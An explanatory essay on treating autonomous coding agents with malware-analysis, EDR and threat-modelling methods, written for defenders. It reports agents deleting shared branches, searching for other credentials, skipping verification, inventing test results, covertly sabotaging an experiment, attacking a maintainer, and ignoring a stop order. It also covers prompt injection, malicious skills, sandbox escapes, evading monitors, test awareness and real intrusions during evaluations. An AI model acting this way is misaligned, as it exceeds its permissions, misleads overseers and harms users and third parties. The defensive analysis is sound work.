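# Applying malware analysis and endpoint detection to autonomous coding agents

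## How do defenders examine malicious software, and how does a coding agent work?

Malware analysis is the study of what harmful programs do, how they hide, and what traces they leave on a machine. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that organisations install on laptops and servers to catch such programs, and the people behind them, while they are active. It records activity on each machine, matches the records against rules, and blocks or reports what looks like an attack. A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as shell commands and file edits, and software on a computer runs them, until a programming task is complete.

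Many coding agents run on machines that EDR protects, and their actions resemble an intrusion closely enough to set off rules written to catch attackers.

### Reading a sample and running it

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines malware partly by intent, as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive code or otherwise compromise the victim's systems. An analyst who has only a suspicious file cannot inspect intent, but can read the file or run it.

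Static analysis means reading a program without running it. The analyst extracts any readable text, lists the operating-system functions the program calls, and translates the machine code into something a person can follow. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025), an analysis of one attacker's toolkit, gives the usual aims, which are to find internet addresses, URLs and file paths written into the code and to infer the program's behaviour without the danger of running it.

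Malware authors respond by packing their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the real code inside a small wrapper that unpacks it at launch. Anyone reading the file then sees little more than the wrapper. In *Delphi Scanner* (2026), the share of malware that the static detector caught differed by about five percentage points between packed and unpacked programs. Even a skilled reader can't see some things in the file, such as code that the program will download later or rewrite as it runs.

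So analysts also run samples, which is called dynamic analysis. In the procedure that Souppaya and Scarfone describe, an incident handler copies the sample to an isolated test system, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Tools on the uninfected outer system record which processes start and which connections they open. Afterwards, the handler replaces the infected image with a clean copy. However, a program can check where it is running. Many malware families change their behaviour when they detect a virtual machine or a debugger, according to *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026), and a small research field works on tricking them into continuing anyway. Even if a program behaves normally, a run shows only what it did that time, with those inputs.

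Either kind of analysis yields knowledge about one sample, which defenders then have to apply across thousands of machines. The oldest way is a signature, a pattern such as a distinctive run of bytes that identifies a known file. Reputation systems add circumstantial evidence, such as who signed the file, where it came from and how many other machines have it. Both methods identify a particular program, which can be useless when an attacker alters the code for each victim. Brosolo, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Security through the Eyes of AI*, call signatures inadequate against malware that keeps rewriting itself.

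Behavioural rules flag programs by what they do. For instance, a rule might report any process that encrypts hundreds of documents within a minute, whatever its file name. Some products also learn what is normal for a machine or a user and report departures from it, which is known as anomaly detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) notes that this approach can catch abuse that nobody foresaw, but that an attacker may be able to train the system to treat that abuse as normal.

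### How EDR handles an event

EDR starts with sensors, small components on each machine that record events such as a process starting, a file changing or a connection opening. The resulting stream is called telemetry. Many sensors monitor system calls, the requests that every program must make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, before it can open a file or start another program. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, prefer monitoring at this level because it operates independently of the program being observed. They work for Sysdig, which sells such monitoring, but their technical point is sound, because a program can leave things out of its own log much more easily than it can avoid making a system call to open a file.

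Each record of a new process includes the process that started it, so the EDR software can join the records into a process tree. Much of a record's meaning depends on its place in that tree. Word processors, command shells and download tools are all ordinary programs, but a word processor that starts a shell, which then starts a download tool, is a common sign of a malicious document.

Behavioural rules run over the events and the tree. When a rule matches, it may fire silently, alerting the security team but leaving the program alone, or it may block the action. The choice depends on how much the team trusts the rule. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that a badly written signature can block harmless activity, so teams often run a new rule silently for a while before letting it block anything.

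An analyst then triages the alert. That involves reading the surrounding tree, looking up the user and the machine, perhaps phoning the user, and deciding whether this is an attack. If it is, the analyst has a few standard responses, in rising order of disruption:

- kill the process;
- quarantine the file, moving it to storage where it cannot run but someone can still study it;
- isolate the machine, cutting its network connections.

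Souppaya and Scarfone point out that disconnecting an infected machine to isolate it may not stop the damage, and that some malware overwrites the disk when it loses contact with its controller. They also accept that an organisation may leave an infected machine connected if losing its services would do more harm than the infection.

### A shared catalogue of attacks

Analysts need common names for what they see, and most use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. MITRE, an American non-profit, began it in 2013 for a project on using endpoint telemetry to find intruders who had already got in. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action, such as getting credentials, and a technique as the means, such as dumping stored passwords. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, and a procedure is what a particular attacker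 did.

The current version of MITRE ATT&CK, from October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks and cloud services, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). It also lists the kinds of record that reveal them, such as process creation, command execution and file access. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) announced that the Defense Evasion tactic had been split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Detection rules carry these labels, and *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, from the security vendor Elastic, explains how its customers can update theirs. Identical alerts from early 2026 and that autumn may therefore have different labels, which matters when comparing older and newer data.

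In MITRE's example of a procedure, an attacker uses PowerShell to get into the Windows process that holds login secrets in memory and copies the secrets out. PowerShell is Microsoft's administration tool and comes with Windows. Attackers like such built-in tools because they then need less software of their own, so there is less for signatures to match, and reputation systems approve the tools as trusted software. The defender therefore has to judge the command, its parent process and what came before it. This is hard even without AI, because administrators and programmers use the same tools all day for legitimate work.

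### One turn of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by an OpenAI engineer (Bolin, 2026), explains how Codex, the company's coding agent, handles a developer's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model runs on a remote server and returns text. The harness, the program around the model, carries out all of the agent's work on the developer's computer. It runs the actions the model chooses, returns the results to the model and applies permission settings.

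The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs shell commands), the permissions in force, the current folder and the developer's request. The model replies with either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something. In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The command has not yet run on the laptop. OpenAI's *Local shell* states that the service only returns the instruction and the developer's own machine executes it.

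The next step is the permission check, which differs between products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness compares the command with deny rules, then with rules that require asking the user, then with allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. A fixed set of read-only commands, including `cat`, normally runs without asking the user. For many other commands, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, the harness asks the developer to approve or refuse the command. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. According to Anthropic, the harness enforces the permission rules, not the model, so text in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the rules permit.

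If the command passes, the harness starts a short-lived shell, runs the command, and appends the output to the prompt. It sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now use the file's contents to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, which ends the turn. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The harness usually also saves a session transcript, which records instructions, model output, actions and results.

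Hernández and Lo Prete monitored this loop from the kernel and recorded five passes in ten seconds, each with its own disposable shell. The developer saw a single answer, while the kernel logged 64 program launches and a process tree several levels deep. To an EDR sensor, a working agent therefore appears as a parent process that keeps a connection open to a remote server and starts one shell after another. Some of its work doesn't appear this way, because Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run inside the harness's own process.

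Those shells run with the user's permissions, because an operating system grants access to accounts and a program normally gets the access of whoever started it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can use any command the user could run. On a typical developer's laptop, that gives it access to other projects' source code, keys for servers and cloud accounts, and command-line tools already logged in to outside services, without anyone having to grant that access for a particular task. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that the helper programs that supply an agent with extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, also have the user's permissions when they run locally. The agent's own access tokens usually sit in a predictable folder in the user's home directory, where any other program running under that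 account can read them.

A permission rule decides whether a command runs, but it does not reduce what the command can access once it is running. A sandbox does, by restricting which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* draws this distinction and recommends using the two together. Without a sandbox, an agent starts its first task with access that an intruder would have to work to gain, and much of ATT&CK catalogues the techniques intruders use to gain it.

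### How much an alert is worth

Every detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful actions that it misses. An analyst looking at an alert wants a different number, the precision: the share of alerts that concern something harmful. Precision depends on the two error rates and also on the base rate *p*, the share of all actions that are harmful to begin with:

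precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

The numerator is the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged, so it covers every alert. The formula is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson applied to intrusion detection, calling the result the Bayesian detection rate. Judging a detector by its error rates alone, without considering how rare attacks are, is the base-rate fallacy.

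When harmful actions are very rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so the harmless part of the denominator is roughly the false positive rate. The harmful part can't exceed *p*, even if the detector catches every attack. For half of all alerts to be real, the false positive rate must therefore be about as small as the base rate, or smaller. Catching more attacks does little for precision. Axelsson found that large differences in detection rate hardly changed it, and that on a small office network of his day, the false positive rate had to fall to around one in 100,000 before a clear majority of alarms were real.

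He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to keep pace. Coding agents fit that forecast fairly well, since they launch dozens of programs to produce a single reply. His assumption about the people reading the alarms is less well supported, because he had no experiments on security staff. He relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, who seem to stop trusting a warning device well before half its alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, while acting on every one is expensive.

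All rates in the formula must also use the same unit. Axelsson estimated that an average intrusion leaves about ten audit records, so he grouped his records into events of about that size. For a coding agent, the unit could be a system call, a shell command or a whole session. The base rate differs for each, so a false positive rate per session cannot be combined with a base rate per command.

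## Which threat model fits an agent that is trying to help?

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who or what might cause harm, what they are after and what they can reach. Analysts usually assume that malware serves someone whose goals oppose those of the machine's owner, and that this person hides it, makes it survive restarts and clean-ups, and adapts to defences. The phishing attacks described in *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Team, follow this pattern. The attackers plan how to avoid detection before they send anything, plant malware on the victim's machine, and in longer attacks plan again using what they have learned.

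Analysts rely on these assumptions when the evidence is ambiguous. If a suspicious program deletes a log file, they infer that it is trying to hide. If it looks for a second password after the first one fails, they infer that it is trying to break in. A coding agent may do the same things because the disk is full or a login has expired.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

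- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning how much an action will affect. It might take a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: text that someone has planted in a file, web page or tool output redirects the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
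- A misaligned model: the language model pursues a goal of its own.

The malware assumptions fit the attacker behind a prompt injection and may fit a misaligned model, but they do not describe an overeager or mistaken agent. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see misaligned models in practice, although its September 2026 assessment of real intrusions found biased reasoning and recklessness in models that were still pursuing a task.

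Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give overeagerness a formal definition. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or by implication. An action *op* is overeager when

op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

Here W(op) is everything the action changes, such as files, processes or network connections, and R(op) is everything it reads. *S* is a list of sensitive places the researchers fixed in advance, including the folder of SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and the history of past commands. So an unauthorised action counts if it changes anything or reads something sensitive. A deletion the agent considers but never carries out does not count.

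This formula doesn't include intent, so an honest mistake can satisfy it, as can an action caused by an attacker's text. Qu and colleagues exclude attackers by using non-adversarial prompts, though one of their scenario families is named after compliance with prompt injection. Anthropic's distinction between overeagerness and mistakes is also unclear. Anthropic lists an earlier deletion of remote branches as overeager, yet traces it to an instruction that the agent misinterpreted.

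It is harder to establish how often each cause occurs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The language model took a wrong action in 130 reports and failed to follow instructions in 56, while 21 involved prompt injection. A report could have several causes. In 50 reports, the agent had understood the task but widened its scope. These figures probably understate injection, because users cannot report a theft they never notice. The reports of incidents that the affected user never noticed came from security researchers and typically concerned stolen credentials.

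### Five incidents from Anthropic's log

Anthropic illustrates the problem with five examples adapted from its internal incident log:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.
- An agent met an authentication error partway through a task. It began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.
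- A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.
- An agent wanted to share a script for debugging, so it prepared a command to post the script on GitHub Gist, a service for publishing pieces of code.
- A deployment failed a preliminary check. The agent ran it again with an option that skips verification.

Each of these agents was carrying out a request or trying to get past something that blocked the request, and none had a goal opposed to the user's. None established persistence, which for malware means installing something that would let it return later. The accounts don't mention concealment, but they are brief and leave out what each agent told its user afterwards.

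The agent with the authentication error and the agent with the failed deployment both adapted to an obstacle by looking for a way around it, as an intruder would. Their goal was different, though a list of commands doesn't show this. They were trying to continue their tasks, and any token that let them do so would have been enough.

An experiment by Qu and colleagues gives stronger evidence about goals. They ran Claude Code on pairs of prompts identical except for a passage stating what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of those without it. Malware would behave the same either way. The result is less reassuring about risk, because users rarely list what is off limits. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across several agents and language models, but its tasks were designed to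 provoke such behaviour, so the figure does not estimate the everyday rate.

Public reports also contain more deception than Anthropic's five examples. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm it had done, it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Giving a false account is a serious fault in a tool that reports on its own work, but doing so after the event is weak evidence of a plan to avoid detection, and most of the agents failed to notice the damage.

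### The malicious insider

A coding agent that runs with its user's permissions is in much the same position as an insider, who already has legitimate access. The CERT Insider Threat Center warns that insiders' knowledge and access let them bypass security measures by legitimate means.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make this case for language models inside US government agencies. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can do damage, and argue that a misaligned model supplies both. They also note that official definitions of insider risk include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so malice isn't required.

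This is persuasive about access and consequences, but less so about behaviour. Official guidance describes malicious insiders as acting for personal benefit or out of a grievance, and nothing in Anthropic's five examples resembles either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) does recount a real case involving something like a grievance. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

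The same researchers also looked for misaligned behaviour in simulations. In one, an agent worked on a fictional research project, and its colleagues decided to run an experiment it had objected to. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In the transcript described most fully, it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did, though many of those ten intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 runs and then told the team.

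The malicious insider threat model fits the covert runs well but the open ones badly, because in the open runs the agent announced that it was overriding a decision. The counts are also weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs included a remark that it might be in a test.

To distinguish a mistake from a goal of the model's own, Lynch and colleagues consider what the model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. A security team with a recording of a single session can do only part of this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as a misaligned agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment. It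 concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent. This conclusion follows from the definition and is not evidence that such agents exist.

### The unintentional insider

The CERT Insider Threat Team defines an unintentional insider threat as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access and who, without malicious intent, unwittingly causes harm or makes serious harm substantially more likely. The team later added "unwittingly" to stress that such people mostly don't understand the effect of what they do.

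They may still break rules on purpose. A footnote gives the example of a guard who doesn't check badges and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. The guard knew the rule and meant no harm, much like the agent that skipped verification to get a deployment through.

Unintentional insiders also include people manipulated by outsiders. Of the team's 110 cases, 44 involved phishing or other social engineering. A planted instruction on a web page works on an agent roughly as a phishing email works on an employee. The category therefore covers overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and prompt injection, which is more of Anthropic's list than any other kind of insider covers.

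The comparison with an employee is weakest on learning. An employee who has caused an incident will probably remember the warning, but in 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness had condensed a long session and dropped the user's instruction from the agent's prompt. Agents ignored an instruction in 38 reports, including some of those 28.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics in a file. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

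The code that wrote the output was correct. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the operators and the user who ran it, and no way to state which one it was using for a particular file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later defined the problem formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input not influence trusted data.

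Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's article, applies Hardy's idea to AI agents. Prompt injection is the obvious match, because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's permissions. The idea also explains the search for tokens, which involved no stranger. The user's account gave the agent much more authority than the request did, and nothing kept the two separate.

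Coding agents are harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's code already treated statistics and debugging output separately, and only lacked a way to pass that distinction to the operating system. In a coding agent, the user's request and the attacker's text reach the language model in the same prompt. The model has to work out whose instructions to follow, and prompt injection is an attempt to make it get this wrong.

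### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have long studied machines that cause accidents while working as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions between components as well as for broken ones. In one of its examples, no part failed. A Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a missile in a better position, which was live.

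The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Next comes a diagram of what controls what. For each command that a controller can give, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe:

- when the controller does not give it;
- when the controller gives it;
- when it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
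- when it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. Leveson and Thomas note that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. Likewise, they would not give an agent the power to delete if deleting were always unsafe. An analyst might describe the clean-up incident as the agent giving a delete command while colleagues still need the branches. The deployment that skipped its check is a command given in the wrong order.

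The method also handles honest mistakes well because it includes the controller's model of the process it controls. The software on the Mars Polar Lander mistook false signals from its landing legs for a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy makes the same sort of error.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI-assisted safety tools, treating the language model as one controller among several, alongside the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The method can therefore accommodate a language model, but it doesn't estimate how likely an unsafe command is, and it is little help in predicting what an agent with its own goal would try next.

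### What each threat model predicts

The entries on refusals below are mostly inferences from how each threat model explains harm.

| Threat model | Goals | Concealment | Reaction to a refusal | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Opposed to the owner's | Planned from the start | Tries another route to the same target | Continues until it succeeds or someone removes it |
| Malicious insider | Personal benefit or grievance | Likely, behind legitimate access | Waits, or uses other access | Continues while motive and access last |
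| Unintentional insider | The organisation's, carelessly pursued | Not intended; may not notice the harm | Usually complies, but may bend a rule to finish the job | Recurs until habits change |
| Confused deputy | Those of whoever supplies the request | None by the deputy; an attacker may disguise the request | The request fails and the deputy does nothing more | Recurs whenever someone supplies the same input |
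| Hazard analysis | Not needed to explain the accident | Not considered, though poor feedback can hide harm | Depends on the controller's design | Recurs in the same context until the design changes |

How an agent responds to a refusal is a poor test of whether it is hostile. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the reason, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and calls in the user. Anthropic describes this limit as a backstop against agents that are "compromised or overeager", since either kind may keep trying. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that an agent could often reach a file by another route after the harness had refused the first one, which an attacker would also do.

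Concealment is more informative, provided investigators distinguish attempts to avoid detection from inaccurate reports. Rerunning the task, where possible, can also help. Behaviour that disappears when the user clearly states the scope suggests overeagerness, while behaviour that appears only after the agent reads a certain file suggests prompt injection.

### Several threat models in one session

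A malware sample gets its purpose from its author, and that purpose usually stays the same even if the program downloads new code. An agent's next action depends on a prompt that grows with every command, so its behaviour can change within minutes while its process, user account and permissions stay the same.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failed deployment. The agent misreads a server's name and restarts the wrong one, which is an honest mistake. It then meets an authentication error and uses a token meant for another project, which is overeager. Finally, it opens a web page about the error, follows instructions an attacker planted there, and sends the token elsewhere, which makes it a confused deputy.

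Delegation adds another route. A main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own prompt. Anthropic reviews a subagent's full history of actions when it finishes, because text it read while working may have hijacked it. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so work the user never requested looks authorised.

Similar changes can happen without an attacker. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped its user with a fraud and then acted against him in the same session. It was working on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company, and at his request it sent investors a notice with a misleading figure. After finding stronger evidence that he had diverted money to himself, it passed facts from his files to a lawyer. He told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors.

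It therefore makes more sense to classify each action than to classify the agent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this. It assumes that the request is harmless but that the agent may err, exceed the user's intent or follow untrusted content at any step. It does not list a misaligned model among the causes. Canale and Soulis propose asking whether a tool is authorised instead of whether its behaviour is malicious, which is a better question for most agents. Their reason is that an agent's actions are by construction those its user asked for, but Anthropic's examples contradict this. The user who wanted old branches cleaned up had authorised the tool but not the deletion on the shared server.

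### What holds whatever the intent

Much of a malware threat model describes the machine rather than the adversary, and that part needs little change for a coding agent. It starts with the assets, the things an owner could lose. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder, and it deleted all five files in it, including the only copy of the credentials for a live database. Malware built to destroy data would have caused the same loss.

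Entry points, the places where outside influence can get in, also remain part of the threat model, but an agent has more of them because any text it reads can be one. Ordinary malware can also arrive through an agent. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent building a project that depends on a malicious package. The package's build script reads the user's SSH key, while the agent and the user see only a routine build command. Hardy called such Trojan horses the companion problem to the confused deputy, because anyone who runs a program lends it their authority. A vague request or an error message can set off an overeager action without any outside influence.

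The damage an agent can do depends on what its account can access, whatever it is trying to do. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview also starts from access, describing a threat from a model with "powerful affordances within an organization". In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files, personal files and secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved at least partly permanent loss.

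## Can an agent be examined before use, as a malware sample is?

An agent's behaviour can change partway through a session, so examining it beforehand cannot show for certain how it will behave. Security teams can still learn something by inspecting its parts and running it, as they would with a suspicious file.

### Reading the parts

A malware sample's code largely determines what the program can do, apart from anything it downloads later. A coding agent's harness is also ordinary code, but reading it mostly shows that it will run whatever permitted commands the model returns. Those commands depend on the model's weights, its instructions and any text it processes while working.

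A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and nobody can yet read them as a list of things the model will do. Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, help a little. Anthropic used two of them in its September 2026 assessment of intrusions by its own models. One describes the model's internal activity in a paragraph of English, and the other scores how strongly that activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. Anthropic cautions that the descriptions can include invented details and that the scores cover only single words. Both tools need a running model, so they are more like a debugger than like static analysis. Most customers can't use either one, because the weights stay on the vendor's servers. For the same reason, they can't compute a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) to check that today's model is the one they tested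 last month.

The things a team adds to an agent are much easier to inspect:

- Editor extensions are ordinary programs that run inside a developer's code editor.
- Skills are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.
- MCP servers come with descriptions of their tools, which the model reads when deciding how to use them.
- Configuration files hold permission rules and standing instructions, and may list commands for the harness to run automatically.

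A scanner can search all of these for known malicious code, unfamiliar web addresses, hidden text and unusually broad permissions. One such review, *ClawHavoc* (Koi Security, February 2026), classed 341 of 2,857 skills as malicious on ClawHub, a public marketplace for users of an agent called OpenClaw. It linked 335 of them to a single campaign, in which a skill's set-up instructions told the user to install a supposed prerequisite that was really password-stealing malware. The 12% share therefore mostly reflects one campaign on one open marketplace, and does not show how common malicious skills are in general.

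Those skills were also fairly easy to identify as malicious, because they led to conventional malware. A skill that contains only prose is harder to judge. An instruction to attach configuration files to every bug report might be sensible in one company and leak passwords in another. A skill can also direct the agent to a web page that the page's owner can rewrite after the scan. Approving a fixed version of a skill and reviewing every change protects against edits to the skill, but not to the page.

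### Why one clean run is weak evidence

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so an agent given the same task twice may issue different commands, read different files as a result, and diverge further from there. A clean run shows only one of the ways the agent might behave.

Suppose that every session has the same probability *p* of including a harmful action, and that sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful action in *n* sessions is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

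upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

After one clean run, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. After 300 clean runs it is about 1%, so an organisation with 10,000 sessions a day could still have about 100 harmful ones daily. Lowering the bound to one a day would take roughly 30,000 clean runs.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be zero, but 300 runs are too few to exclude 1%. The calculation assumes that testers notice every harmful action. If they miss some, the bound has to be divided by 1 − FNR, the share of harmful sessions they catch. Missing half of the harmful sessions doubles the bound to about 2%.

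More seriously, the bound applies only to sessions like those in the test. Three hundred runs of one task provide little evidence about other tasks. If the test projects are small and tidy, but real projects contain expired logins, misleading names and text from strangers, even a million clean test runs give no bound for real projects.

### Tests in a weakened sandbox

Testers can learn more from each run by making misbehaviour easy, as Anthropic does with a deliberately weakened sandbox. In November 2026, Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reported an improvement in the company's latest model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with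 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The drop from 39% is large enough to matter, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% probably isn't. Anthropic chose scenarios in which crossing the boundary was possible and useful, so none of these figures is an everyday rate. The results also depend heavily on the scenarios. In a different set, covering software engineering, data work and system administration, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The two tests don't show that Mythos 5.2 is worse than Mythos 5.1.

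These tests measure whether a model crosses a boundary without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has also tested whether models can do so undetected when told to try. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the result shows what the model can do. A team deciding how much to rely on a sandbox also needs to know what the model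 tends to do, which Anthropic's 3.1% measures.

### Agents that suspect a test

Like malware that checks for an analyst's machine, language models often consider whether someone is testing them. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower figure that Anthropic published about the same model. Anthropic's auditing system combines transcripts with readings of the model's internal activity, and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in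 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for it.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that a deceptive model able to recognise tests could appear benign in them and act differently once deployed. Malware that detects analysis machines poses almost the same problem, but it is easier to counter. Its check is code, which an analyst can find and remove, or defeat by disguising the machine. An agent may suspect a test because of anything it reads, such as an oddly tidy project or a message from a colleague that sounds machine-written, so there is no single check to remove. The nearest equivalent is steering, which means altering the model's internal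 activity during the test. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this. Evaluators can also measure the suspicion directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models both for sabotage of safety research and for the ability to distinguish an evaluation from deployment.

Agents also differ from malware in how they respond to being tested. Malware that detects an analyst behaves better because its author wants it to pass, whereas an agent that thinks it is in a test may behave worse, reasoning that nothing there is real. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, models treated the situation as fake in some way in every run where they did severe harm. A poor test result may therefore overstate the danger in deployment, just as a good one may understate it.

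### Four intrusions during testing

Sometimes the model is wrong about being in a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In September the company added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to obtain a piece of secret information from a fictional company's computers, and its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the released versions' safeguards against hacking. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

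The incidents differed in what the models appeared to believe:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
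- An internal research model checked whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a full replica. It broke into an outside system, then realised its mistake and stopped.
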